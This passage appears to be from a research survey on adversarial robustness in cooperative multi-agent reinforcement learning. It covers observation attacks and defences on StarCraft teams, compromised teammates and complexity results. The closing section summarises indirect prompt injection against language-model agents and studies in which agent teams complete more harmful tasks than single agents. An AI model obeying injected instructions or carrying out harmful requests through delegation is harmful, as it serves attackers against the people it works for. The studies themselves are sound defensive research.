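Zhang and colleagues had already proved the first two results for a single agent. In their three-state example, the best ordinary policy earns 100 from every state without an attack and 0 with one. Choosing actions at random earns 50 from every state, while always taking the first action earns 0 from one state and 100 from the other two. Again, no policy is best from every state. This difficulty therefore comes from hiding the state and does not depend on the number of agents.

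The game that Han and colleagues use to prove that an equilibrium may not exist does have one. They changed the earlier game so that matching in M keeps the team in M and differing moves it to D. In the equilibrium, each agent chooses its action by tossing a fair coin, whatever it sees, so the agents' actions match half the time. Neither agent can change this alone, because its partner's choice is still random, and the attackers can't change it because the agents ignore what they see. Han and colleagues overlook this case when they argue that an equilibrium would require the agents always to match if the game starts in M and always to differ if it starts in D.

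The theorem is still true, and a simpler example with a single agent proves it. Suppose the world is permanently in either state 1, where action A is rewarded, or state 2, where action B is rewarded, and the attacker can show the agent either state. In an equilibrium, an agent that starts in state 1 must get as much reward as it would by always choosing A, and the attacker must be unable to reduce that reward. The agent must therefore choose A whatever it sees. By the same argument for state 2, it must choose B whatever it sees, which is a contradiction. Adding a second agent that doesn't affect the reward extends the example to a team.

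He, Han and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions. Han and colleagues describe the key condition as a bijective mapping for the attackers' policies, so that each true state corresponds to its own false state. They show that if such a mapping is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary game with relabelled states. Agents who know the mapping can reverse it to recover the true state. The condition excludes attackers who destroy information by showing the same false state for two different true states. According to *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023), the existence proof converts the game into an equivalent two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

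For a team with one reward, the missing equilibrium matters less than it might seem. He et al. wanted a concept that also covered agents with different interests, and they accept that maximising the worst case is natural when all agents share a reward. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome for a team. In the changed game, the coin-tossing equilibrium earns 50, whereas always matching earns at least 99 under any deception. Always matching fails to be an equilibrium only because, when the game starts from D, one agent could raise the total from 99 to 100 by switching permanently to the other action.

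### Showing teammates different states

If all the agents always saw the same false state and shared random numbers to coordinate their random choices, a team would be equivalent to one agent choosing a joint action. But attackers can show a team's members different states. Han and colleagues give this as the reason single-agent methods don't solve their game.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two states are equally likely, and the right action is A in one and B in the other. The team earns 1 if both agents play the right action, 0.5 if both play the wrong one, and 0 if they play different actions. The table compares two team policies against a single controller that receives both agents' readings and chooses both actions. If the readings disagree, the controller plays A for both agents.

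| Policy | No deception | Both readings false | One reading false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent follows its own reading | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both agents always play A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One controller compares the readings | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

An attacker does more damage by deceiving one agent than by deceiving both, because two deceived agents still choose matching actions. Always playing A prevents this but lowers the team's reward by 0.25 when nobody is attacking.

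If the attacker can falsify both readings, the best guarantee is 0.75 for both the team and the single controller. The attacker can make the two states look the same, so neither the team nor the controller can do better than guess. In this example, the team is more fragile than the single controller only when it trusts its readings.

If the attacker can falsify only one reading, the single controller has an advantage. It earns 1 without an attack and 0.75 with one, whereas the separate agents must choose between earning 1 without an attack and being safe under one. The advantage comes from having both readings in one place, so teammates who could compare readings over a secure channel would do equally well. With message certificates like those of Sun and colleagues, agents can tolerate some false messages if enough correct ones remain.

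### Preparing for the same worst case

Teammates can also fail to coordinate because each one prepares for a different danger. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, study this problem when the environment is uncertain, such as when a simulator differs from the real world. Their theory doesn't cover false observations.

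To make a single agent robust, researchers often replace each action's value with its value in the worst environment considered possible. QMIX relies on the agents' individual best actions together forming the team's best joint action. Qu and colleagues show with a counterexample that this can fail when the values are replaced separately for each teammate.

For instance, suppose the weather may be windy or calm. Agent 1 contributes 0 in wind and 10 in calm weather, whatever it does. Agent 2 can choose plan A, which contributes 5 in wind and 1 in calm weather, or plan B, which contributes 3 in either. If agent 2 maximizes its own worst-case contribution, it chooses B, because B always contributes 3 and A may contribute only 1. But the team's total is lowest in wind, where it is 5 under plan A and 3 under plan B, so agent 2's choice makes the team's worst case worse.

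The remedy is for all agents to use the environment that is worst for the team:

$$Q_i^{\text{rob}}(h_i, a_i) = Q_i^{P^{\text{worst}}}(h_i, a_i)$$

Here $P^{\text{worst}}$ is the environment that gives the lowest team value for the team's robust joint action. Qu and colleagues prove that the agents' separate choices then agree with the team's robust choice, and that this holds for QMIX and two related methods. As long as the real environment is among those considered, the robust team value is a lower bound on the true value.

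The proofs assume that the agents' observations together reveal the full state, and that a suitable set of individual values exists for every environment considered. The second assumption is restrictive for QMIX, which cannot represent every cooperative task. In tests on StarCraft and a simulated heating and cooling system, the robust versions did better than the originals when conditions differed from training. A single agent doesn't face the problem of mismatched worst cases, because its worst case is also the whole system's. But a team's agents can be trained centrally against a shared worst case, so they don't need to communicate afterwards.

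### Teammates who may be compromised

Engineers call a failure Byzantine when a faulty component keeps running and may do anything, including the most harmful thing possible. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models a team in which any member may fail this way and the others don't know which. At the start of an episode, each agent $i$ receives a hidden type $\theta_i$, which is 0 if it is loyal and 1 if an attacker controls its actions. The paper assumes that at most one agent is compromised and that it stays compromised until the episode ends.

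The team can plan for this in two ways:

$$\text{ex ante: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(s)\Big] \qquad \text{ex interim: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid h)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

In both cases the attacker's policy $\hat{\pi}$ does as much harm as it can. In the ex ante case, the agents plan using only the initial probabilities $p(\theta)$ of which agents are compromised. In the ex interim case, each agent updates these probabilities from its history $h$ with Bayes' rule. Suppose a teammate has a 10% chance of being compromised, and it makes an odd move that a loyal agent makes 5% of the time and a compromised agent 50%. The probability that it is compromised rises to 53%, and to 92% after a second such move. An agent that tracks these probabilities can keep cooperating with teammates it has reason to trust.

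Li and colleagues prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist when there are finitely many agents, states, observations and actions, though the agents may have to act randomly. They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst attacker. The proof relies on the agents' beliefs converging to the truth. A compromised agent that acts loyally until a decisive moment gives the others little to learn from, and a StarCraft battle may end before beliefs converge.

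The experiments used MAPPO with an added network that estimates which agent is compromised. In StarCraft, four Marines fought three, and the attacker controlled one of the four. Under attack, the trained team came close to the maximum reward of 20 and did about as well as a team that knew which member was compromised. Without an attack, it performed as well as ordinary MAPPO.

A version without the belief network did worse. In one battle, the compromised Marine advanced, and two teammates at half health retreated as though help had arrived. This left a weaker Marine exposed, and the enemy killed it. The team with the belief network concentrated its fire and protected its weakest members.

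The belief network also helped against attacks it wasn't trained on. Averaged over a range of attacks and random failures, the method beat the alternatives by about 6% in two simpler tasks and 25% in StarCraft. By contrast, He and colleagues designed their algorithm for false observations, and it withstood them but failed when an attacker controlled an agent's actions.

### When the attacker hides during learning

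In Li and colleagues' work, the agents' beliefs start from known probabilities, and training reveals who was compromised. Sun and Wang (2026) assume neither in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*. A central learner announces an action for every agent, and a fixed but unknown group of compromised agents may replace its own actions after seeing the whole plan. The learner sees the plan, the reward and the next state, but never the actions the agents actually took.

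Let $W(\pi)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ guarantees under the worst interference and $v^*$ the best such guarantee. In episode $k$ the learner uses policy $\pi_k$ and can expect a reward of $m_k$ under the interference that actually occurs. Over $K$ episodes, the total shortfall in security is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(v^* - W(\pi_k)\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (v^* - m_k) + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(m_k - W(\pi_k)\big)}_{D_K}$$

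The term $D_K$ measures how far the actual attacks fell short of the worst ones. Sun and Wang give a learning method whose expected total shortfall is at most

$$\tilde{O}\big(H^2 S \sqrt{AK}\big) + \mathbb{E}[D_K]$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of joint actions, and $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average per episode shrinks towards zero.

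No learner can remove the second term. Suppose plan X fails only if agent 1 misbehaves and plan Y only if agent 2 does. If the compromised agent behaves well throughout training, the learner cannot tell from the data which plan is safe. Sun and Wang prove that in such cases the shortfall can grow in proportion to $K$ even though the team keeps earning full reward. A constant worst-case attack makes $D_K$ zero, so an attacker that waits is more dangerous than one that does this.

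What the attacker knows also matters, because it affects whether the learner needs to randomize. If the attacker sees the learner's plan first, some fixed choice of action for each step and state is optimal. If the attacker must commit before seeing the plan, the learner may have to act unpredictably.

This guarantee covers only part of what makes a team difficult. If a central policy controls the team and every agent can see the state, the problem is the same as controlling a single robot whose motors may have been hijacked. The number of agents still matters through $A$, because five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents algorithms that avoid this kind of growth. They apply to games where each agent has its own interests and are designed to find a weaker kind of equilibrium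 than a Nash equilibrium.

### The cost of finding a plan

The clearest theoretical gap between single agents and teams exists even without an attacker. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares how hard it is to find the best plan for a single agent and for a team over a limited number of steps.

| Who decides, and what they see | Complexity class |
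|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete |
| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete |

Computers can solve problems in the first class in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This is provably impossible for the last class, which includes Dec-POMDPs. Nobody has proved it impossible for the middle class, and known exact methods for that class take exponential rather than doubly exponential time.

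The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a huge grid so that neighbouring tiles fit together. Each of two agents learns the position of one random cell and must name a tile for it, without knowing the other's cell. They lose a point if their two tiles could not both appear in those cells in one valid tiling. To guarantee that they never lose a point, they must agree in advance on a valid tiling of the entire grid. With 20 binary digits for each coordinate, the grid has about a trillion cells, yet the game can still be described briefly. A single controller that saw both positions would only have to name two compatible tiles.

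The difficulty arises because the agents have different information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the last jump in the table to the lack of a common belief about the state, and notes that a channel that made all observations public would reduce the team's problem to the centralised one. But real channels may be limited or resource-intensive. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they considered, presumably because the agents still have to decide what is worth sending. They also identified useful classes of team problems that can be solved in polynomial time, so not every team faces the worst case.

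These results matter for robustness because they apply to training against an attacker. Han and colleagues prove that their game becomes a Dec-POMDP once the attackers' policy is fixed. With one agent, it becomes the partially observable problem in the middle row of the table. So finding the best reply to a known attacker can be much harder for a team than for a single agent, at least if the agents use their memory and need an exact answer. Deep learning finds only approximate answers in either case, and the complexity classes don't show how much worse a team's approximation will be.

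The attackers have an easier problem. If the team's agents act only on their current observations, attackers who know the true state and work together face the problem in the top row of the table. The number of attacks they can choose from still grows exponentially with the number of agents, as the number of joint actions does.

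## Whether attacks and defences from image classification carry over

Most practical methods for protecting a real team, which complexity results don't provide, come from image classification, often by way of single agents. Their assumptions suit photographs better than a team's observations.

### How an observation differs from a photograph

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs, all of the same kind. StarCraft observations are much smaller. In their 2026 study of interaction-breaking attacks, Lee and colleagues list 30 numbers per agent on the map 3m, 80 on 2s3z and 162 on 1c3s5z. Lin and colleagues counted 96 on 2s3z, probably because the network also receives the agent's last action (one of 11) and its identity number (one of five). If so, their attacker could change the identity number and make the network treat the victim as a different team member, which a faulty sensor would not do.

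A "small" change is also harder to define. A limit that keeps changes to a photograph invisible has no obvious counterpart for a StarCraft observation, which mixes distances, health and unit types. If distances are scaled so that 1 equals an agent's nine-unit sight range, an error of 0.1 shifts an enemy's apparent position by 0.9 units, enough to make it seem out of firing range. A unit's type cannot change slightly, because it is a discrete category. Lin and colleagues treated every feature as continuous, but they noticed no major difference when they left the discrete ones unchanged.

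An attack on an image classifier succeeds when it changes the label, but the degree of success of an attack on a team depends on the measure used. In *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the fast gradient sign method reduced an undefended team's win rate on 2s3z by 95%, from 100% to 5%, but its reward by only 39%, from 20 to 12.2.

Someone who uploads a picture to a classifier controls every pixel, but an attacker who wants to change what a robot observes usually has to intercept the data passing from its sensors to its policy. An attacker with that access has little reason to keep the changes small. Lin and colleagues' attack also needs the victim's parameters, although they suggest that an attacker could train a copy of the network or estimate the gradient from trial changes.

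Image researchers can compare results on RobustBench, but multi-agent researchers have no standard attack, although they share StarCraft maps. Four studies have used the fast gradient sign method against undefended QMIX teams on the 2s3z map, and the teams won 5%, 9%, 29% and 58% of their games. The teams won 5% when Guo and colleagues attacked all five agents, changing each input by at most 0.05, and 9% in the MARLSafe tests, which used the same limit. In the other two studies, Lin and colleagues attacked one Stalker, and Lee and colleagues attacked one random agent at each step with a limit of 0.1.

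Other studies use different environments as well. *RoMFAC* (2022) allowed changes of 0.075 in battles between groups of 64 agents. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) allowed changes of 0.02 to observations and 0.05 to actions in predator-prey games.

### Two budgets side by side

Lin and colleagues' main attack changed the victim's observation by a total of 8.33 on average. That is 0.087 for each of the 96 features, or 4.3% of a range from −1 to 1. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 3.1% of a pixel's range. These percentages are similar, but other measures give very different comparisons.

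| Measure | StarCraft attack | CIFAR-10 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average change per input | 4.3% of the range | At most 3.1% |
| All changes added up, in full ranges | 4.2 | At most 96 |
| Change to a single input | 45% in one step, in some versions | At most 3.1% |

The last row differs so much because the attack has no such limit on each feature. A version with fixed steps of 0.9 changed the observation by 6.34 in total, or about seven steps, so on average it left at least 89 of the 96 features unchanged.

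A few large input changes can affect a network's output more or less than many small ones, depending on the network. Suppose a linear score has 96 inputs, one with a weight of 10 and the rest with a weight of 0.1. Moving every input by 0.062, or 3.1% of its range, shifts the score by 1.2. Moving only the input with weight 10 by 0.9 shifts the score by 9, with less than a sixth of the total change. If all the weights were 1, the small changes would shift the score by 6 and the single large change would shift it by 0.9.

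The 8.33 figure is also the average change the attack made, whereas 8/255 is the maximum change allowed. Lin and colleagues' attack needed almost no change at many moments, so it must have needed much more than 8.33 at others. For these reasons, the two budgets can't be ranked, and the similar percentages don't show that the team was as fragile as an image classifier.

### Four single-agent defences on QMIX

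Guo and colleagues adapted four single-agent defences to QMIX. The simplest trains the team on attacks made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Policy regularisation adds a penalty when a false observation could change an agent's preferred action. The third defence, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), had protected the single HalfCheetah controller. In the fourth, PA-AD, the attacker uses a learned "director" to pick a wrong action for each agent, then a gradient step to look for a false observation that induces that action, much as in Lin and colleagues' attack.

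The attacks disturbed every agent at every step, with a limit of 0.05 on 2s3z and 0.2 on three smaller maps. The table gives percentage win rates over 32 games on two of these maps.

| Map | Training | No attack | FGSM | ATLA | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | Ordinary | 98 | 0 | 81 | 0 |
| 3m | FGSM | 92 | 97 | 97 | 77 |
| 3m | Policy regularisation | 34 | 97 | 94 | 82 |
| 3m | ATLA | 90 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
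| 3m | PA-AD | 100 | 97 | 90 | 97 |
| 2s3z | Ordinary | 100 | 5 | 90 | 2 |
| 2s3z | FGSM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| 2s3z | Policy regularisation | 98 | 95 | 98 | 95 |
| 2s3z | ATLA | 100 | 3 | 100 | 13 |
| 2s3z | PA-AD | 100 | 95 | 100 | 97 |

Three of the defences carried over well, at least under attack. The regularised team on 3m did much worse when nobody attacked it, probably because its later training took place under constant attack.

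ATLA failed because its attacker was too weak. On 2s3z, that attacker must output about 400 numbers at each step, 80 for each of five agents, while PA-AD's director chooses five actions. Guo and colleagues also had trouble with exploding gradients during training. An undefended team still won 90% of its games against the ATLA attacker, so training against it did little to make a team robust. Adding agents weakened this defence because it made the attacker's task harder to learn, a problem PA-AD largely avoided.

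The other results may be too favourable. Guo and colleagues tested the defended teams only against the kinds of attack used in training, at the same budgets, and trained them for about twice as long as the ordinary team.

### Policies that change gradually

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, developed a related defence called ERNIE and proved a guarantee for smooth policies. A policy is $L$-smooth if, for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

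$$\|\pi(\cdot \mid s) - \pi(\cdot \mid s')\|_1 \le L \, \|s - s'\|$$

The left-hand side adds up the changes in all the action probabilities. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the attacker can shift what the policy sees by at most $\varepsilon$, the expected future reward changes by no more than

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, this is $20{,}000 \, L\varepsilon$. The future reward lies between −100 and 100, so it cannot change by more than 200. The guarantee is therefore informative only if $L\varepsilon$ is below 0.01, which means that the false observation changes the action probabilities by less than one percentage point in total, and few useful policies are likely to meet that condition.

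Bukharin and colleagues point out that their proofs also hold for teams if one treats the joint action as a single action. The constants get worse, however. If the action probabilities of five agents can each change by 0.01, those of the joint policy can change by up to 0.05. Another of their theorems shows that a smooth environment always has a nearly optimal smooth policy, but its limit on $L$ grows with $|A| \log |A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. That factor is 26 for one agent with 11 actions and about 1.9 million for five such agents, who have 161,051 joint actions. These are upper limits, so a real team may do far better.

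In training, ERNIE adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{k} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(\pi_k(o_k + \delta), \, \pi_k(o_k)\big)$$

For each agent $k$, ERNIE uses a few gradient steps to search for the change $\delta$ that most alters the policy's output, as measured by $D$, and penalises the resulting change in output. Training was unstable when updates simply alternated between the agents and $\delta$, so ERNIE also calculates how the worst $\delta$ will move when the agents' parameters change, and accounts for this in each update. An extension penalises large changes in the estimated team value when one agent's action changes, so that the team relies less on any one member.

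In tests with four traffic-light agents, ERNIE kept more of its reward than the ordinary algorithm when car speeds, traffic flow or the road layout changed. The extension also helped when an attacker changed a random agent's action 3% or 5% of the time. Training on random noise instead of using ERNIE protected the team against noisy observations but not against changed car speeds. The observation tests used only noise, not a worst-case attack.

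Smoothness can also be the wrong goal. A StarCraft unit should act differently when an enemy is 5.9 units away than when it is 6.1 away, because it can shoot the enemy only at the shorter distance. Bukharin and colleagues accept that many environments are only partly smooth, but argue that a policy that depends on sharp boundaries is usually fragile.

### Certificates for a whole team

Randomised smoothing, another method from image classification, gives a guarantee for each individual decision. It adds random noise to an input many times and takes the network's most common answer. If that answer is common enough, no change within a certain distance can alter it. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculate this distance for each agent $n$:

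$$d_n = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_n) - \Phi^{-1}(q_n)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $p_n$ is a cautious estimate of how often the agent picks its most common action, $q_n$ is the corresponding estimate for its second most common action, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the certified distance is 0.128 for an agent that splits 90% to 10% between two actions, and 0.025 for one that splits 60% to 40%. The team's certified distance is that of its least robust agent, so a single agent with a 60% to 40% split limits the whole team to 0.025.

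A larger team also needs more certificates, and each may be wrong because it is based on a finite sample. A team of five that plays for 60 steps needs 300 certificates. If each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, there is a 26% chance that at least one is. Requiring stronger evidence for each certificate would reduce this risk, but fewer decisions would qualify. Mu and colleagues instead limit the expected proportion of wrong certificates, and weight each agent's test by how much the agent matters to the team reward. They leave out agents that fail the test, so the certificate for a state covers only the remaining agents.

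Mu and colleagues use a tree search to find a lower bound on the team's reward, which a certificate that an action won't change doesn't directly provide. They tested the method on teams of two and four agents. For a single agent, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gets a guarantee on the expected total reward more directly, by playing whole episodes with noisy observations and recording the results.

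These certified distances are small compared with the changes that attacks on StarCraft teams make. If Lin and colleagues' attack moves seven features by 0.9 each, the total change has a length of about 2.4, nearly 19 times the distance of 0.128 in the example. Adding more noise would extend the certificates, but the agents would have to play well with very noisy observations. The certificates also don't cover an agent whose actions the attacker controls.

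### Breaking the interaction between agents

ROMANCE, a method from 2023, prepares teams for attacks on actions by training them against a varied population of attackers. As Lee and colleagues describe it, an evolutionary procedure looks for $n$ attackers, with parameters $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$, that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_{\text{opt}}(\phi_j) - \alpha L_{\text{div}}(\phi)$$

The first term is lower when the attackers reduce the team's reward more, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is higher when the attackers' behaviours differ more. This variety should make the team less vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks, but the objective does not cover attackers unlike those in the population.

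Lee and colleagues designed their own attack to disrupt the agents' influence on each other instead of directly lowering the reward. It splits the team into two groups and measures how much the second group affects the first. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two groups' actions, $o_1'$ what the first group observes next, and $h$ the history so far. The mutual information has two parts:

$$I(o_1', a_1; a_2 \mid h) = I(o_1'; a_2 \mid a_1, h) + I(a_1; a_2 \mid h)$$

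The attack reduces the first part by hiding the features that reveal most about the other group, which in practice hides each group from the other. A network learns to predict an agent's next observation from its own action, a teammate's action and the history. Lee and colleagues then replace the teammate's action with one from another moment. If the prediction of a feature gets much worse, that feature carries information about the teammate. The attack sets the features whose predictions worsen most to zero. In an example on 8m with one agent in the first group and seven in the second, it hid 35 of the 80 numbers in the agent's observation, and these matched the ones that describe its seven teammates.

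For each agent in the first group, the attack reduces the second part by picking the available action with the lowest estimated influence. In the battles Lee and colleagues examined, this made units retreat.

In theory, the second part should be zero for this kind of team. Once every agent's history is known, the joint policy is a product of separate policies, so one agent's choice gives no further information about another's. The estimates presumably reflect correlations between actions in the recorded games. The attack on actions is therefore better understood as a heuristic that works than as a way to minimise true influence.

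The defence, called IBAL, trains a QMIX team against this attack with new random groups in each episode. The first group never contains more than half the team. Whenever the team wins at least 80% of its games, the maximum probability of interfering with actions rises by 10%. Lee and colleagues compared IBAL with earlier defences, including WALL, which trains against the Wolfpack attack on helpers. The table shows win rates in per cent, averaged over six StarCraft maps.

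| Training | No attack | FGSM | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 97 | 74 | 68 | 40 | 6 |
| FGSM | 97 | 97 | 71 | 61 | 9 |
| ERNIE | 97 | 85 | 72 | 55 | 7 |
| ROMANCE | 98 | 84 | 89 | 64 | 14 |
| WALL | 98 | 89 | 92 | 92 | 14 |
| IBAL | 99 | 93 | 93 | 86 | 86 |

Every earlier defence helped to some extent against other attacks it had not been trained on, but helped little against the interaction-breaking attack. Training on gradient attacks raised the win rate under that attack only from 6% to 9%, and training on the Wolfpack attack raised it to 14%. IBAL did well against every attack, although WALL did better against the Wolfpack attack on four of the six maps.

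The interaction-breaking attack was stronger than the gradient attack. The gradient attack changed one agent's inputs by at most 0.1 at each step, while the interaction-breaking attack could hide nearly half of an agent's observation and also replace actions. It isn't surprising that a defence against the gradient attack failed against the interaction-breaking one.

IBAL's advantage also held beyond QMIX and these maps. With MAPPO on 2s3z, the interaction-breaking attack cut an ordinary team's win rate from 98% to 11%, while a team trained with IBAL won 95% of its games under the same attack. When 15 agents foraged for food on a grid, ordinary teams succeeded 54% of the time under attack and IBAL teams 96%. Protection was weaker on three SMACv2 maps, where unit types and starting positions vary between battles. IBAL teams won 33% to 50% of those games under attack, compared with 5% to 11%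 for ordinary teams. IBAL took 56 hours to train on average, compared with 47 for ordinary QMIX and about 100 for ROMANCE and WALL.

### Teams with missing units

Lee and colleagues also disabled randomly chosen units, which then stood still for the rest of the battle. This comes close to comparing a compromised teammate with an absent one, which the earlier attack studies did not do. The table gives win rates in per cent.

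| Map | Units disabled | Ordinary QMIX | Best earlier defence | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 | 0 | 3.1 | 25.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 1 | 5.2 | 55.4 | 93.5 |
| 2s3z | 1 | 0 | 8.3 | 81.7 |
| 8m | 1 | 13.3 | 25.4 | 87.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 | 80.8 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 2 | 35.4 | 50.0 | 71.0 |
| MMM | 1 | 51.0 | 81.2 | 92.7 |
| MMM | 2 | 1.0 | 27.1 | 58.1 |

On 2s3z, the ordinary team won no games with one unit disabled, the same win rate as under Lin and colleagues' attack. The IBAL team won 82%. Four active units can usually win this battle, so most of the ordinary team's loss came from its dependence on the fifth unit rather than from losing that unit's own contribution. This supports Lin and colleagues' suspicion that cooperating agents come to rely on each other too much, and shows that different training can remove most of that dependence. But on 3m, even the IBAL team won only a quarter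 of its games, so the third Marine's own contribution matters much more.

In replays of the IBAL teams on 8m, weakened units fell back while a healthier one held the front, and the team then concentrated its fire. On MMM, if the attack drove the medical unit away, injured units walked over to it, healed and came back. Some caution is needed about the exact figures, because Lee and colleagues used tests with a disabled unit to choose the group size and the number of hidden features. A disabled unit may also draw enemy fire, which an absent one can't do.

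### What the masking contributes

Lee and colleagues tested whether hiding the features mattered by training versions of IBAL that disturbed the same features in other ways. On 8m, the team trained with masking won 88.4% of its games, compared with 78.1% for random noise and 38.5% for gradient perturbations. On MMM, the win rates were 88.7%, 71.9% and 77.6%, in the same order.

Masking did best on both maps, but its lead over gradient perturbations was 50 points on 8m and only 11 on MMM. The order of the other two methods also changed between maps, and the results with noise on MMM varied by 22 points between runs. The large gap on 8m may therefore reflect that map as much as the gradient methods.

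It is also unclear what this experiment tested. Lee and colleagues say the test disabled one unit, but their figures for masking match those they report under their own attack, not the 87.0% and 92.7% in the table above. If the test did use their attack, the team trained with masking had the advantage of facing a familiar disturbance.

### The pattern from vision

Many image defences failed against new attacks that stayed within the budget the defences were meant to withstand. In teams, by contrast, training on one gradient attack carried over fairly well to a stronger one when the observation budget was fixed. Guo and colleagues' FGSM-trained teams won between 77% and 94% of their games against PA-AD. The severe failures came when the kind of attack changed, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that robustness to one type of disturbance poorly predicts robustness to another.

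Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning repeats part of the pattern seen in image classification, since teams tend to do best against the attack they trained on and may collapse under a different one. But only an adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence and kept within that defence's budget, could show that the defence never really protected the team against small errors. The team's failure when it can no longer see its teammates doesn't show this.

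SAJA comes closest for defended teams of this kind. It takes 20 gradient steps on false observations and 20 on altered actions, using each defended team's own networks. When it attacked all three predators, a MADDPG team trained with PA-AD lost 6.9% of its reward and an undefended team lost 5.4%. Guo and colleagues conclude that better training may make a team more vulnerable because it gives the attacker clearer gradients.

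That conclusion is premature. The losses were 9.7 and 7.3 points, but the reward typically varied by about 70 points between episodes, so the difference could easily be chance even with 2,500 episodes per test. The defended team also earned more under attack, 131 points compared with 127. Random changes of the same size lowered the undefended team's reward to 128, almost as far as SAJA did, which suggests that the attack was weak. SAJA also used the same general method against every defence.

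Lee and colleagues tested IBAL against attackers from new training runs, but none of those attackers had learned to exploit IBAL's particular weaknesses. One way to train such an attacker would be to keep the trained team fixed and teach one member to lower the team's reward, as in the first step of Lin and colleagues' attack. Xue and colleagues' message filter became much less effective when they retrained an attacker against it in a similar way.

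## Whether teams of language-model agents show the same pattern

Most cooperating agents in use in 2026 are language models that coordinate by writing to each other. The evidence on cooperative MARL comes mainly from games, simulators and small robots, and may not apply to these language models.

### How these teams differ from learned ones

Unlike the agents in a QMIX team, those in a language-model team have usually never trained together. Anita Srinivasan (2026) describes deployed systems in which a main agent delegates parts of a request to specialised agents, often built by different companies. Lin and colleagues suspected that agents come to rely too much on each other as they learn to cooperate. Agents that a developer has only just put together can't have become reliant in this way, so if these teams are fragile, at least part of the reason must be different.

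Language-model agents also exchange open text, so they can't combine messages by taking a median, as a vehicle can with each number in the feature maps it receives. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* that older guarantees for distributed systems assume messages with fixed meanings and may not carry over. A perturbation budget is also hard to define for text, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

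Finally, language models receive instructions and data through one channel, and current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A web page can therefore give a language model a new goal, whereas a false distance can make a StarCraft unit shoot at the wrong moment but can't change its goal. Hiding instructions in material that an agent will read is called indirect prompt injection, and it works on single agents. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

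### The same harmful request, alone and in a team

Studies of language-model teams also often lack a single-agent comparison. In *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of these teams. They distinguish between weaknesses that a team inherits from its members and weaknesses that interaction makes worse. Telling the two apart requires running the same attack on a single agent. Of 21 evaluations where this was possible, six included such a test.

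Hagag and colleagues made one of the most careful comparisons, giving the same harmful requests to a single agent and to 12 team designs while keeping the wording and scoring fixed. The attacker is a malicious user, and no agent is compromised. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed alone and in teams with four specialists. In a star, a central agent instructs the specialists. In a chain, each agent works on the previous one's output, and in a mesh, all the agents talk to each other directly.

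| Harmful tasks | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in a web browser | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| 160 in writing code | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| 44 on a desktop computer | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

The team completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in 27 of 36 comparisons across the 12 designs and three sets of tasks. The desktop results are based on very few tasks, as 4.5% is two tasks and 15.9% is seven.

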